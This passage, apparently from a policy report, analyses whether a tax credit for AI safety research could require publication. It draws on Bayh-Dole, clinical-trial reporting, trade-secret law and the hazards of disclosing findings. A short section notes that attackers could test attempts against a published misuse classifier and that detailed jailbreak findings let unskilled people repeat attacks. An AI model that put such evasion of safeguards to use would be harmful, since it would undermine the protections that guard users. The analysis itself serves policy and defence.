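- The owner is not taking effective steps to put the invention to practical use.
- The owner and its licensees are not reasonably meeting a health or safety need.
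- They are not meeting requirements for public use in federal regulations.
- They have broken, or never made, a required agreement to manufacture in the United States.

The health or safety ground could in principle apply to AI. If a university used federal money to invent a way of detecting deception in models and licensed it to only one developer, another developer could ask the agency to march in. But a licence would give the second developer only permission to use the patented method, not the code, training data or practical know-how that made it work.

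### Disclosure to the government is not publication

The Bayh-Dole Act allows agencies to withhold information about an invention for a reasonable time so that the owner can apply for a patent. Most invention reports go into iEdison, a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) database that is closed to the public.

Publishing can make it harder to comply with the Act. It starts the one-year limit for filing a US patent application, and the agency can then require the recipient to decide on ownership by 60 days before that year ends, instead of within the usual two years. The Act treats publication as a risk to patent rights, which fits its aim of bringing inventions to market.

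The public can eventually read about an invention if someone patents it, but recipients of federal funding often don't patent theirs. GAO found that of roughly 50,000 inventions reported in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, recipients had chosen to own 56% and declined to own 21%. They were still deciding on 18%, and the rest were biological materials or research tools that they did not plan to patent.

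In 72% of cases where recipients declined ownership, they said the invention had little commercial potential. The patent and accounting evidence suggested that companies lose least by publishing findings like these. The agency can take over an invention the recipient doesn't want, but if it also sees no use for a patent, the Act doesn't require either of them to publish.

Some recipients told GAO that they decline ownership because a trade secret or copyright protects the invention better than a patent, particularly for software. Much AI safety research produces software or training methods, so a law that relies on patents to make results public may work less well for AI than for drugs or machinery.

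### Why the Act would not cover a tax credit

The Bayh-Dole Act applies to research under a "funding agreement", which means a contract, grant or cooperative agreement with a federal agency. A company that claims a tax credit has no such agreement. No agency chose the project or agreed to pay for it, and the IRS may learn of the project only when the company files its tax return.

Even some direct federal payments fall outside the Act. GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2026) gives the example of "other transaction agreements", which let agencies buy research without following many of the usual rules for contracts and grants. If some money that an agency pays directly to a company isn't covered, a reduction in the company's tax bill isn't either.

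The existing US research credit also excludes research to the extent that the government or another customer pays for it, so the same dollar of spending shouldn't normally both come from a federal grant and earn the credit. A project can still involve both, and the Act covers work that the government funds "in whole or in part". If a federal grant paid for a tenth of Matrix's project and Matrix claimed the credit for the rest, the grant, not the credit, could bring the resulting invention under the Act.

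Congress could copy parts of the Act into a safety credit, including the duty to report inventions and the government's licence. But it would have to name an agency to receive the reports, since a tax credit has no funding agency. It would also have to add a duty to publish, because the Act doesn't include one.

### Has the government ever used march-in rights?

No federal agency has ever used its march-in rights. Agencies have declined about a dozen petitions from outsiders, most of whom were trying to get the Department of Health and Human Services to lower the price of a drug or other medical product.

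One of the best-known march-in cases involved Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug that could cost an uninsured patient $178,000 a year. Three of its patents came from federally funded research at the University of California. In 2023 the department refused to march in, partly because patients could already get the drug. It also doubted that march-in would lower the price, because the proceedings would be long and the patents had little time left. Delay would be a bigger problem for AI, where a safety method may be out of date years before its patent expires.

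The power to march in can affect behaviour even when it goes unused. Several people told GAO that the threat gives agencies leverage over owners who neglect their inventions. But when NIST proposed in 2023 to let agencies consider a product's price in march-in decisions, universities opposed the draft in all 52 of their comments. In most, they said that companies would be less willing to license inventions if the government might step in later. GAO notes that there is no direct evidence on the effects of march-in, because no agency has tried it. As of December 2025, NIST had no timeline for finishing the guidance.

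The Commerce Department came closest to using the march-in power in August 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a review of Harvard's federally funded research and inventions. IPWatchdog's *Lutnick Warns Harvard of Plan to March In on Patents* (2025) reported that he accused the university, in a letter to its president, of failing "to live up to its obligations to the American taxpayer". Higher Ed Dive reported that the patents could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

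The letter made two threats, which the law firm MBHB distinguishes in *From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause*. One was to march in and license Harvard's patents to other organisations, and the other was to take ownership of inventions that Harvard had not reported or claimed on time. A university could therefore lose more by missing a deadline than by failing to use an invention, because an owner keeps its patent after march-in.

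Six months later, GAO reported that no agency had ever exercised march-in rights. The Commerce Department does not appear to have taken ownership of any Harvard patent or announced the result of its review.

The letter arrived during a much wider dispute between the Trump administration and Harvard. The Bayh-Dole Coalition, a group that supports the Act, responded that the government must apply its oversight "evenly to preserve trust in the system". Any condition that officials rarely enforce carries a risk of selective enforcement. If most recipients sometimes miss a deadline, officials can overlook this for years and then use it against an organisation that the government dislikes for other reasons. AI companies might have the same worry if a publication condition were so vague that most of them were in breach.

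### How fully do recipients report their inventions?

For its 1999 audit, GAO compared two official records of federally funded patents: the statement of federal support that the owner must include in the patent, and a register of the government's licences. Of 2,083 patents issued in 1997 that appeared in at least one record, only 128, or 6.1%, appeared in both.

This figure overstates the recipients' failures. GAO asked 22 of them about 348 patents for which the government had no licence on file. In 93 cases the recipient could show that it had sent the licence, and in another 161 it said that it had filed one for an earlier version of the application. Much of the problem was poor record-keeping by the government, but GAO also found 11 inventions that the recipients had never reported.

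More recent records are better but still have gaps. GAO's *National Institutes of Health* (2023) examined 19,055 patents from research funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), with application dates from 2012 to 2021. About 2,700 (14%) did not fully or correctly acknowledge NIH's support. Some of the patents' owners may simply have named the wrong agency or grant.

Both audits started from patents, so they were unlikely to find inventions that recipients had kept secret. Such secrecy is the failure that matters most for a publication condition. iEdison doesn't prompt recipients to confirm that an award produced no inventions, so an agency that receives no report can't tell whether the recipient invented nothing or failed to report something. Agency officials and others told GAO in 2026 that some recipients probably fail to report inventions, but nobody knows how many.

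NIST says that requiring such confirmations in iEdison would mean redesigning the system, and that most awards don't produce an invention anyway. The Department of Energy uses a simpler check. It asks recipients to certify at the end of an award that they have reported everything, and officials search patent records for anything missing. The certificate at least makes someone at the company take responsibility for the claim. The patent search would be less useful for AI safety, since many findings are never patented.

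### Duties to publish and duties to provide free access

Rules about publishing research can impose a duty to publish, which requires researchers to release their results, or a duty to provide access, which requires only that any paper they publish be free to read.

| Rule | Must researchers release their results? | Must published papers be free to read? |
|---|---|---|
| Bayh-Dole Act | No | No |
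| NIH public access policy | No | Yes |
| Horizon Europe grants | Yes, with broad exceptions | Yes |
| US clinical trial reporting | Yes, in a public database | No |

The NIH policy applies to papers that a journal accepts on or after July 1, 2025. Researchers must send the accepted manuscript to PubMed Central, a free online archive, which makes it public on the day the journal publishes the paper. The previous policy allowed a delay of up to 12 months. Under the new policy, a researcher who never submits a paper to a journal still has nothing to send to the archive.

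If Congress copied this policy into a safety credit, Matrix could keep all its credited research secret and still comply. The policy would do little even for the work Matrix published, because AI researchers already post most of their papers online for free. The bigger problem in AI safety is research that companies never disclose.

A separate NIH data policy goes further. Since 2023, NIH has expected researchers to share the data needed to check their findings by the time they publish or the award ends, whichever comes first. The policy also covers data from unpublished work, though researchers can justify limits on sharing for legal, ethical or technical reasons. This is closer to what a safety credit would need, because researchers can't avoid the deadline by leaving a study unpublished. But outsiders might not learn much from the data without an explanation of what the researchers were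 trying to do.

Horizon Europe, the EU's main research funding programme, requires companies and universities that receive its grants to share their results publicly "as soon as feasible". They can hold results back to protect intellectual property or their "legitimate interests", or to comply with security rules. Partners in a joint project normally get 15 days' notice before one of them publishes, and can object if publication would significantly harm their interests.

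The exception for legitimate interests could cover a great deal, including a company's commercial interest in keeping a training method from its competitors. The proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation mentions only security as a reason for redaction, so on paper it is stricter than the EU's rule. Horizon Europe also pays much more for the results, since its research grants can cover the full eligible cost of a project. Companies seem unlikely to accept tougher terms for a 25% credit.

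Under Horizon Europe, however, recipients still have obligations when the exception applies. For up to four years after a project, they must make their best efforts to use the results or get someone else to use them. If nobody is using the results a year after the project ends, the recipients normally have to advertise them on an EU website. This helps when a company has lost interest in a finding, but it helps less when the company is already using the finding and wants to stop others from using it.

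### How long can results stay protected?

Some US programmes give companies a fixed period of secrecy. Under SBIR awards, which pay small businesses to develop new technology, a company can mark the technical data and software it produces as protected. The government can use this material but generally can't show it to outsiders for at least 20 years after the award date. Before 2019, the minimum was four years for most agencies.

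Cooperative research and development agreements, under which a company works with a federal laboratory, provide a shorter period of confidentiality. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but not money. It can keep commercially valuable results of the joint work confidential for up to five years, even if someone requests them under freedom of information law. Trade secrets that the company brought to the project stay confidential for longer.

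When either period of protection ends, the government has more freedom to use or release the information it holds. The company still doesn't have to publish anything, whereas researchers under an embargo must publish once it ends. If Matrix tested a model with a federal laboratory and the laboratory never released the results, they could remain unknown long after the five years ended.

A fixed period has an advantage over an exception for "legitimate interests", because everyone knows when it ends and nobody has to judge a company's motives. But these periods are far too long for AI, where even an 18-month delay might outlast the models. The 20-year protection is easier to justify for the small companies that receive SBIR awards than for a large AI developer, because small companies have the most to lose from disclosure.

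### Do companies obey a duty to publish? The case of clinical trials

US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials, usually companies or universities, to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database. They must do this whether or not the treatment worked and whether or not anyone writes a paper. The rule covers most trials of drugs and medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, but not the earliest safety trials of drugs or small feasibility studies of devices.

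Results are due within a year of the trial's primary completion date, as FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* explains. This date is when researchers finish collecting data on the main outcome. A limited exception applies mainly to sponsors still seeking approval for a product or a new use of one.

This rule is much easier to check than most publication conditions would be. Sponsors have to register a trial around the time it begins, so a public entry exists before anyone knows the result. They submit results in a standard format, and staff at the National Library of Medicine review them for quality. Anyone can look up a trial that finished two years ago and see whether its results are missing.

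Compliance is still poor. According to GAO, the health department's inspector general found that only about half of NIH-funded trials reported results on time in 2019 and 2020, and blamed weak monitoring and enforcement by NIH. NIH could have withheld money from researchers who broke the rules, but that power evidently isn't enough if the funder doesn't check for compliance. NIH has since introduced automatic checks for missing results.

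The newest overall figure comes from the FDA, which reported in 2026 that 29.6% of trials highly likely to fall under the rule had passed their deadlines with no results in the database. The other 70% includes trials that reported late, so the share that reported on time is lower. The FDA can't be certain that the rule covers every trial in its analysis, but many results are missing even if it doesn't cover some of them.

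FDA Commissioner Marty Makary accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". Some probably are, since a failed trial can hurt a company's share price. But the figure also includes universities and other researchers, and it doesn't show why results are missing. Some researchers may have changed jobs or put off the tedious task of reporting them. Similar reasons seem to keep some AI safety research unpublished.

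Sponsors have had little reason to fear a penalty. The FDA first sends a private warning, called a pre-notice, and gives the sponsor a chance to fix the problem. If the sponsor doesn't, the FDA can issue a formal notice of noncompliance. A sponsor that still hasn't complied 30 days later faces a fine of up to $10,000 a day, or about $3.4 million if it ignores the notice for a full year.

In practice, the FDA hardly ever gets that far. The law firm McDermott, in *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, counted 232 pre-notices, eight formal notices and no fines since 2013. On March 30, 2026 alone, the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials that seemed to lack results or had not passed the quality review.

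The FDA seems more attentive now. In October 2026, it sent noncompliance letters to two drug companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). It is too early to tell whether the reminders and letters have raised the reporting rate.

An AI safety credit could avoid some of these weaknesses, because the government could withhold the credit until the results appeared instead of pursuing a fine afterwards. But it would start without the trial system's best feature, a public list of trials, which is the only reason we know how many are missing results. Without something similar, such as the advance announcements in the EU's fisheries rule, nobody outside an AI company could tell which safety results were missing.

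## Would companies give up the credit to keep their secrets?

Companies can choose not to claim a tax credit, so a publication condition changes what a company does only if the credit is worth more than the company would lose by publishing. For commercially useful research, the main loss is usually a trade secret.

### What publication does to a trade secret

The owner of a trade secret doesn't have to register it, and protection has no fixed end. But California and federal law both require the owner to take steps to keep it secret, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains. Rivals may not steal the secret, but they can use the same idea if they discover it themselves. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court described the owner's property right as "extinguished" on publication, so a company that published its secret could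 not recover the right by repaying the tax credit.

AI companies have few ways to protect their work besides secrecy. Musser (2026) notes in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that a model's weights come from a mathematical process, so they lack the human author that copyright requires. Patents cover only some AI inventions. Musser attributes most progress in AI to better data, more computing power, management and know-how, which only trade secret law protects.

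Publishing a paper ends trade secret protection only for what the paper reveals. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) gives the example of a developer that invents a better rule for filtering training data. The developer could disclose that it filters the data without giving away the rule. A paper that vague would do the company little harm, but other developers would learn little from it. Under a test like the one the IRS applies to tax-exempt institutes, which requires publishing substantially all the useful information, the developer would have to publish the rule itself.

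Training methods probably lose more value from publication than the other main kinds of safety work, because a rival with similar equipment may need only a good description to copy them.

Misuse classifiers are separate models that screen requests and answers for harmful content, such as help with weapons. A good one blocks few harmless requests, which matters to paying customers, and costs little to run. Much of its value lies in its weights and training examples, so a company could publish the design and keep the rest secret. The same is true of monitoring systems, which watch what AI agents do and flag suspicious actions. Businesses that let agents send email or make payments have good reason to pay for such a system, but the developer's records of past agent behaviour may be harder to copy than the system's design.

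### The break-even point

A company gains by claiming the credit if:

credit rate × research cost > value of secrecy + cost of writing up

The value of secrecy is the profit the company expects to lose if others can read its results, minus anything it gains from publishing, such as easier hiring. A 25% credit on a $10 million project is worth $2.5 million. If writing up the results costs $100,000, the company will publish as long as secrecy is worth less than $2.4 million.

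The value of keeping a result secret depends mainly on how long the company would stay ahead if it didn't publish. A method that brings in an extra $400,000 a month is worth $2.4 million if rivals would take six months to discover it. If they would take a year, it is worth $4.8 million and the company will turn down the credit.

The size of the credit depends on what the research cost, but the value of secrecy depends mostly on what the company discovered. If a team discovers the same method for $1 million, the credit is worth only $250,000, so the company keeps the method secret. A credit based on spending is therefore least effective at getting companies to reveal cheap, valuable ideas.

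The comparison also depends on how the government taxes the credit. The Congressional Research Service explains that, under the existing research credit, a company either gives up deductions equal to its credit or accepts a credit reduced by the 21% tax rate. A $2.5 million credit is then worth $1.975 million after tax. Losing $2.5 million of profit also costs $1.975 million after tax, so the break-even point stays at $2.5 million. Without that rule, it would rise to about $3.2 million.

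A company may also worry that it will publish and then be denied the credit. If Matrix, the imaginary developer, sees a 20% chance that the IRS will reject its claim, the credit's expected value is only $2 million. Vague definitions of safety research would increase the risk of rejection, and Matrix can't take back a paper after a failed audit.

If a company owes no tax and the credit isn't refundable, the credit is worth only what it saves in later years. At a 10% discount rate, a $2.5 million credit that Matrix can't use for five years is worth about $1.6 million today. If Matrix never owes enough tax to use the credit, it is worth nothing. Either way, Matrix gives up the secret on the day it publishes.

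The existing credit partly solves this problem for start-ups. A company with annual receipts of $5 million or less, and no receipts from more than five years ago, can use the credit to reduce its payroll taxes by up to $500,000 a year. But a start-up that spends $10 million on research could reach that cap with the ordinary credit alone. If a safety credit shared the cap, it would give such a company no immediate reason to publish.

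Under the proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, companies could claim the new credit on top of the ordinary one. Matrix would receive the ordinary credit whether it published or not, so the break-even point would stay at $2.5 million. If Congress instead made companies choose one credit for each project, Matrix could keep its results secret and still receive about $820,000, based on the average effective rate of 8.2%. Publishing would then gain Matrix only the difference between the two credits.

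| Matrix's situation | Most it would give up to publish a $10 million project |
|---|---|
| It owes enough tax and gets the ordinary credit either way | $2.5 million |
| It must choose between the two credits | $1.7 million |
| It can't use the safety credit for five years | $1.6 million |
| It never owes enough tax to use the safety credit | $0 |

The ordinary credit could soon become more valuable to AI companies. It covers some payments for rented computers, but not when the company is a computer's "primary user". That may exclude a developer that reserves a block of chips in someone else's data centre. In June 2026, OpenAI asked the Treasury to update the rule, and the law professor Andrew Leahey supported the request in Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026). If Matrix spent $6 million of its project's budget on rented computing, its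 ordinary credit would be worth about $330,000 without that spending and $820,000 with it. If companies had to choose between the credits, OpenAI's change would add about $490,000 to the credit Matrix could claim while keeping its results secret.

### Which projects would companies publish?

If companies can claim the credit project by project, they will publish the projects whose secrecy is worth least to them. Suppose Matrix's $40 million of safety research consists of four $10 million projects. The figures below are invented, and a negative loss means Matrix gains by publishing.

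| Project | Loss from publishing, including the write-up | Without the credit | With a 25% credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous biological knowledge | −$400,000 | Published | Published |
| Interpretability study | −$100,000 | Published | Published |
| Monitoring system for agents | $1.6 million | Secret | Published |
| Training method that reduces deception | $6.1 million | Secret | Secret |

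Matrix claims $7.5 million for three projects, but it would publish two of them without the credit. The government therefore pays 75 cents for each dollar of newly published research, three times the official rate. To get Matrix to publish its training method as well, the government would have to raise the rate above 61%. The four projects would then cost it at least $24.4 million, almost $17 million more than it pays for the three.

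Matrix values the secrecy of its training method because rivals could use the method, so it may also be the result that other developers most want. But a test for dangerous biological knowledge might protect far more people, even though no customer will pay extra for it.

The money for the first two projects isn't necessarily wasted either, because it makes such research cheaper and Matrix may do more of it. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the existing credit raises research spending by about 9% to 34%, depending on how strongly companies respond to costs. A safety credit could therefore lead to more openly published research even if it revealed few secrets. This is a reasonable case for the credit, but it depends more on the subsidy than on the publication requirement.

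Companies could avoid the condition on mixed projects. Matrix could separate the $2 million of work behind its best idea from $8 million of routine testing, then claim the safety credit only for the testing. It could also describe the training method as capability research and claim the ordinary credit.

Requiring Matrix to publish all its safety research to receive any credit would prevent some of this. Publishing all four projects would cost Matrix $7.2 million, less than the $10 million credit, so it would accept the condition. But if publishing the training method cost $10 million instead of $6.1 million, Matrix would refuse the whole credit, and the monitoring system would stay secret too.

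### Would paying only for increased spending help?

The government could avoid paying for existing work by crediting only an increase in spending. Americans for Responsible Innovation already wants companies to spend more than they did the year before. But a company can raise its spending without publishing anything it would otherwise have kept secret. Matrix, for example, could expand its biological testing, publish the results as it always has, and collect the credit.

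A growing company might also have raised its safety budget without the credit, and the base amount in the ordinary research credit has done little to single out research that companies would not otherwise have done.

Crediting only the increase in spending could reduce publication. If Matrix's spending rose by $10 million, as in the earlier example, it would receive $2.5 million. If it had to publish all four projects to get that credit, it would lose $7.2 million by accepting, so it would decline. The smaller credit would save the government money, but the monitoring system would stay secret.

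A base that measured past publication would work better at first. If Matrix published $20 million of research last year and $30 million this year, it would earn a credit on the extra $10 million, which is the amount it spent on the monitoring system. But next year it would have to publish more than $30 million of research to earn anything. If Matrix expected to keep beating its base, publishing an extra $10 million of research now would earn it $2.5 million this year and reduce next year's credit by $2.5 million. A base that moved slowly would reduce this problem, but companies could still hold back papers before the credit began so that their base started low.

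### Trading a secret for a public benefit

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without fair payment, and the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property. That decision also helps explain why a voluntary credit is legally much safer than an order to publish.

The case concerned health, safety and environmental data that Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it could sell pesticides. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the data. In 1978, Congress changed the law so that the EPA could disclose much of this information and eventually use it to assess competitors' products. Monsanto argued that this took its property.

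The Court found no taking of data submitted after the change. Monsanto had chosen to submit that data, knowing the terms, in return for permission to sell. Such an exchange "can hardly be called a taking" if the conditions are rationally related to a legitimate government interest. The Court also rejected Monsanto's argument that the law made it give up a constitutional right in exchange for a government benefit, noting that the company had kept expanding its research and submitting data under the new terms.

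The Court treated data from before 1978 differently where the law had promised secrecy. As Musser explains, the EPA could not use that data to approve competitors' products without compensation. Tax law also promises confidentiality, so if companies sent the IRS detailed research reports under that promise and Congress later ordered their release, the companies would have a stronger claim to compensation. Congress would therefore need to state the publication terms before companies claimed the credit.

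The Supreme Court later narrowed what counts as a voluntary exchange in a case about raisins, summarised in SCOTUSblog's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*. A federal programme required growers to hand over part of their crop as a condition of selling the rest. The government demanded 47% in one year, according to the text on FindLaw. The Court ruled in 2015 that selling produce across state lines is not a "benefit" that the government can withhold until growers waive their constitutional rights.

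After that ruling, a government would have a harder time defending a rule that required AI companies to reveal trade secrets in order to sell their products. A tax credit is different because a company that refuses it can still sell its models and pay tax under the ordinary rules. Neither case involved a tax credit, but a publication condition looks much more like a voluntary exchange than the pesticide rules did. Recapture would also fit this reasoning, as long as a company that broke its promise to publish had to repay the credit but didn't have to release the research.

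Compulsory disclosure carries more legal risk. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that forced tobacco companies to disclose their formulas and gave them no way to seek compensation. According to Musser, this is the only case in which a court has invalidated a whole statute for taking trade secrets. The two judges in the majority disagreed about why. One thought disclosure had destroyed the property completely, while the other weighed its economic effects and the companies' expectations. The case therefore offers little guidance on how much an AI company could be made to reveal.

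### Limits on paying for speech

A publication condition also affects speech, which the First Amendment protects. The government can choose what speech it pays for, but it has less power to use the money to control what recipients say elsewhere. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring groups that received federal money to fight HIV/AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The rule made them express the government's view as their own, even outside the federally funded work.

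By that reasoning, Congress could probably require a company to report the results of the research that earned the credit. A requirement to endorse an official view of AI risk would be much harder to defend. A rule that made companies publish research for which they claimed no credit might also be much harder to defend, which is a legal weakness of the all-or-nothing approach.

California is testing how far a state can go in requiring disclosure without offering anything in return. Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data, covering 12 topics such as its sources and whether it includes personal information. OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries. Elon Musk's company xAI also posted a brief one but sued to block the law, arguing that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according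 to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

On March 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. PPC Land reports that the judge found xAI's trade secret claims too general. The company had described how datasets can give AI companies an advantage, but had not shown that its own data or cleaning methods were distinctive.

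The speech claim came closer to succeeding. The judge found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help customers compare products. Courts usually protect such speech less, so California had to show only that its law directly served a substantial interest and went no further than necessary. According to MLex, the judge concluded that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning, but had not shown that it was likely to win.

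Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard arguments in the appeal on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28. One judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The law remains in force, and the lower court has paused its proceedings. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, so even a win for xAI would not settle whether the law is constitutional.

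In July, the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, urged the court to apply a relaxed test to laws that require accurate information about products (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). In November, however, the Ninth Circuit temporarily blocked California's rules on disclosing indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. It still allowed the state to require reports on companies' own emissions and purchased energy.

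A ruling against California would not necessarily threaten a voluntary tax credit, and might make paying for disclosure more attractive. A law ordering companies to publish safety research could face a stricter legal test than the training-data law does. Courts generally apply their strictest test to compelled noncommercial disclosures, and a technical paper for other developers is less obviously commercial speech than a product summary for customers.

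### Could patents replace secrecy?

A patent lets a company publish an invention and still stop others from using it. That reduces what the company loses by publishing, so a smaller credit might be enough to persuade it to publish. But fewer people can then use the invention, as happened with Celera's genes.

As a compromise, Arbel proposes requiring companies to license patented safety methods to everyone on "fair, reasonable, and non-discriminatory" terms, at modest royalties. The inventor could charge competitors for using the method but could not stop them from using it. This might help Matrix, for which publishing its training method would cost $6.1 million, while the credit covers only $2.5 million. If four rivals each paid $1 million in royalties, Matrix would come out $400,000 ahead, before the cost of the patent.

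Arbel says his approach would give inventors a period of competitive advantage, but he does not say how long it should last or who should set the royalties. The pesticide law in the Monsanto case is one model. For 10 years after a company submitted its data, the EPA could not use the data for a competitor's application without permission. From then until the fifteenth year, a competitor could rely on the data if it offered to pay, and either side could demand binding arbitration if they disagreed about the price. AI would need much shorter periods, perhaps with no exclusive period for methods that prevent serious harm.

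The larger difficulty is getting a patent in the first place. Musser explains that an AI invention must be specific enough to define in an application and more than an abstract idea, such as a description of a new algorithm or model architecture. A monitoring system that blocks an agent's actions in a particular way may qualify more easily than a general principle for training honest models. Some valuable results, such as which mixture of training data works best, may be hard to patent.

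Even a valid patent may be hard to enforce. A rival trains its models on its own computers, and the method it used may not be evident from the finished model, so Matrix might never discover that it was owed royalties. The patent may also be granted too late to matter. Royalties on training methods would therefore often be too uncertain to make up for a lost secret.

Compulsory licensing raises its own constitutional questions, though patents seem to have weaker protection than trade secrets. Musser cites a 2006 appeals court ruling that patent owners cannot bring a constitutional claim when the government infringes their patents, and a 2018 decision in which the Supreme Court called patents "public franchises". Congress could avoid much of this uncertainty by requiring licences only from companies that claim the credit.

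Licensing would be most useful to a start-up that sells a single safety product, such as a patented way to detect deception. After publishing, the start-up could collect royalties from several developers rather than lose its business, provided it could afford lawyers to enforce payment.

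## Which safety findings are dangerous to publish?

The amount a company would lose by publishing a finding is a poor guide to how dangerous publication would be. In the invented example, Matrix expected to gain $400,000 by publishing its test for dangerous biological knowledge, so it would release the test without a tax credit. But a good test may contain questions and model answers that a would-be attacker could learn from, while the training method Matrix most wants to keep secret might be safe to release.

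Most safety research carries little information hazard. For example, a paper on why a method for interpreting a model's internal workings failed is unlikely to help anyone do harm. The exceptions cause harm in different ways, so a remedy that works for one may be useless for another.

### How the harm arises

Researchers who test a model's safeguards sometimes find an attack that works reliably. If they publish every detail, unskilled people can repeat the attack until the developer repairs the model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can repair it for every user at once. When people have already downloaded an open model, the developer can only release a new version, and criminals will keep using the old one. The danger grows if the attack also works on other companies' models, since those companies may not hear of it until the paper appears.

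The overall result of a test for dangerous capabilities is usually safe to publish, and customers and governments can act on it. The detailed results are riskier. A list of the steps on which the model helped most, with its answers, would teach readers how to do some of the dangerous work and show them that the model can help with it. Fixing the model would not end the harm, because the published answers would still be correct.

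Some safety methods also make models more capable. For example, a technique that helps people supervise an AI agent through a long task may let the agent complete longer tasks. Publishing it can cause harm without an attack, because a careless developer can use it to build a stronger model sooner and skip the supervision. People disagree about how much this matters. In Gan's model of a race between laboratories, complete openness about capabilities slows the race down. Of the hazards, this one overlaps most with ordinary commercial secrecy, so a company that cites it to withhold results deserves more scepticism than one that has found a working attack.

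When a test's questions accidentally leak into training data, the test becomes less useful to everyone who relies on it. Delaying publication does little to prevent this, because the questions can leak whenever they are published. The company would have to withhold most of them for as long as it wanted the test to work, and share them only with testers it trusted.

### Weighing attackers against defenders

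Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, propose judging a publication by whether it helps people trying to cause harm more than people trying to prevent it. They deliberately leave out the general benefits of open science, so a paper that fails their test might still be worth publishing.

A paper is of little help to attackers who would have made the discovery themselves or learned it from one another, or to those who can't use it. It most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply the finding but not to make it. Who falls into this group depends on what the researchers release. A scientific insight mainly helps experts, code helps people with less skill, and a trained model helps those who couldn't afford to train one. This complicates a publication condition, because the code and data that outside researchers need to check a result also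 let less skilled attackers use it.

Under the framework, publication's benefit to defenders depends on whether they already knew of the problem, how many more people would work on it after publication, whether an effective fix exists and how hard the fix would be to spread. Publishing software flaws tends to help defenders because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and millions of computers install it automatically.

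In other fields, it is much harder to defend against the misuse of published findings. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors, and the only complete remedy was to replace each building's locks. Some viruses have no vaccine. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

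Shevlane and Dafoe compare much AI research to research on flaws in physical locks, which are hard to fix, more than to research on software flaws, which can often be patched. For example, criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which no one can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

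That conclusion covers AI research in general. Safety research should be safer to publish, since much of it consists of defences, but attackers can also learn from a defence what to avoid. The team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news, built a system to detect its articles. When they used the detector to filter the articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect. If a company published its misuse classifier in full, attackers could test their attempts against it in a similar way.

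Whether a finding is dangerous to publish often depends on whether defenders can act in time. The invented figures below give the average number of months, out of the next 36, in which attackers would know about an unfixed flaw. They are based on the assumptions that private warnings don't leak and that publication doesn't speed up the fix.

| Flaw | Publish at once | Warn those who can fix it, publish afterwards | Tell no one |
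|---|---|---|---|
| Fix takes 3 months, and attackers have a 10% chance each month of finding the flaw | 3 | 0.6 | 27 |
| Fix takes 18 months, with the same 10% chance | 18 | 10 | 27 |
| No fix exists, and attackers have a 1% chance each month | 36 | Not possible | 6 |

When a flaw can be fixed quickly, a private warning followed by publication is far better than immediate publication or silence. When the fix takes 18 months, the warning still helps, but attackers have a long time to find the flaw themselves. Silence is the best option only when no fix exists, and in that case it is much better than the alternatives.

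### The case for openness

People who favour publication often argue that attackers will get the knowledge anyway. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the larger versions of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University then built and released their own version, partly to show that withholding the models was futile.

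AI may be strengthening this argument. If attackers can use their own models to search for flaws, each month of secrecy protects less than it used to. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks.

Shevlane and Dafoe accept that attackers may discover things independently, but they reject the excuse for publishing that some other researcher would soon have published the same result. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is the right question for a tax credit, because the credit's terms would apply to every company that claimed it. Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against thinking only about the most capable attackers. Most criminals can't repeat a laboratory's work, even though a foreign intelligence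 agency may be able to.

Publication also lets outsiders check whether a finding is true. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a model found a better attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The model took about a week, and two of the company's researchers, neither a cryptographer, then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. Companies may soon have more results than their own staff can check, and a mistaken warning about a secret flaw could lead a government to order expensive, unnecessary changes.

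Publication can speed up repairs too. More people look for a solution, users can protect themselves while they wait, and a company whose customers know about a flaw has a stronger reason to fix it. The legal scholar Peter Swire argued in 2004 that openness about software code helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret for long and programmers who learn of them improve the code.

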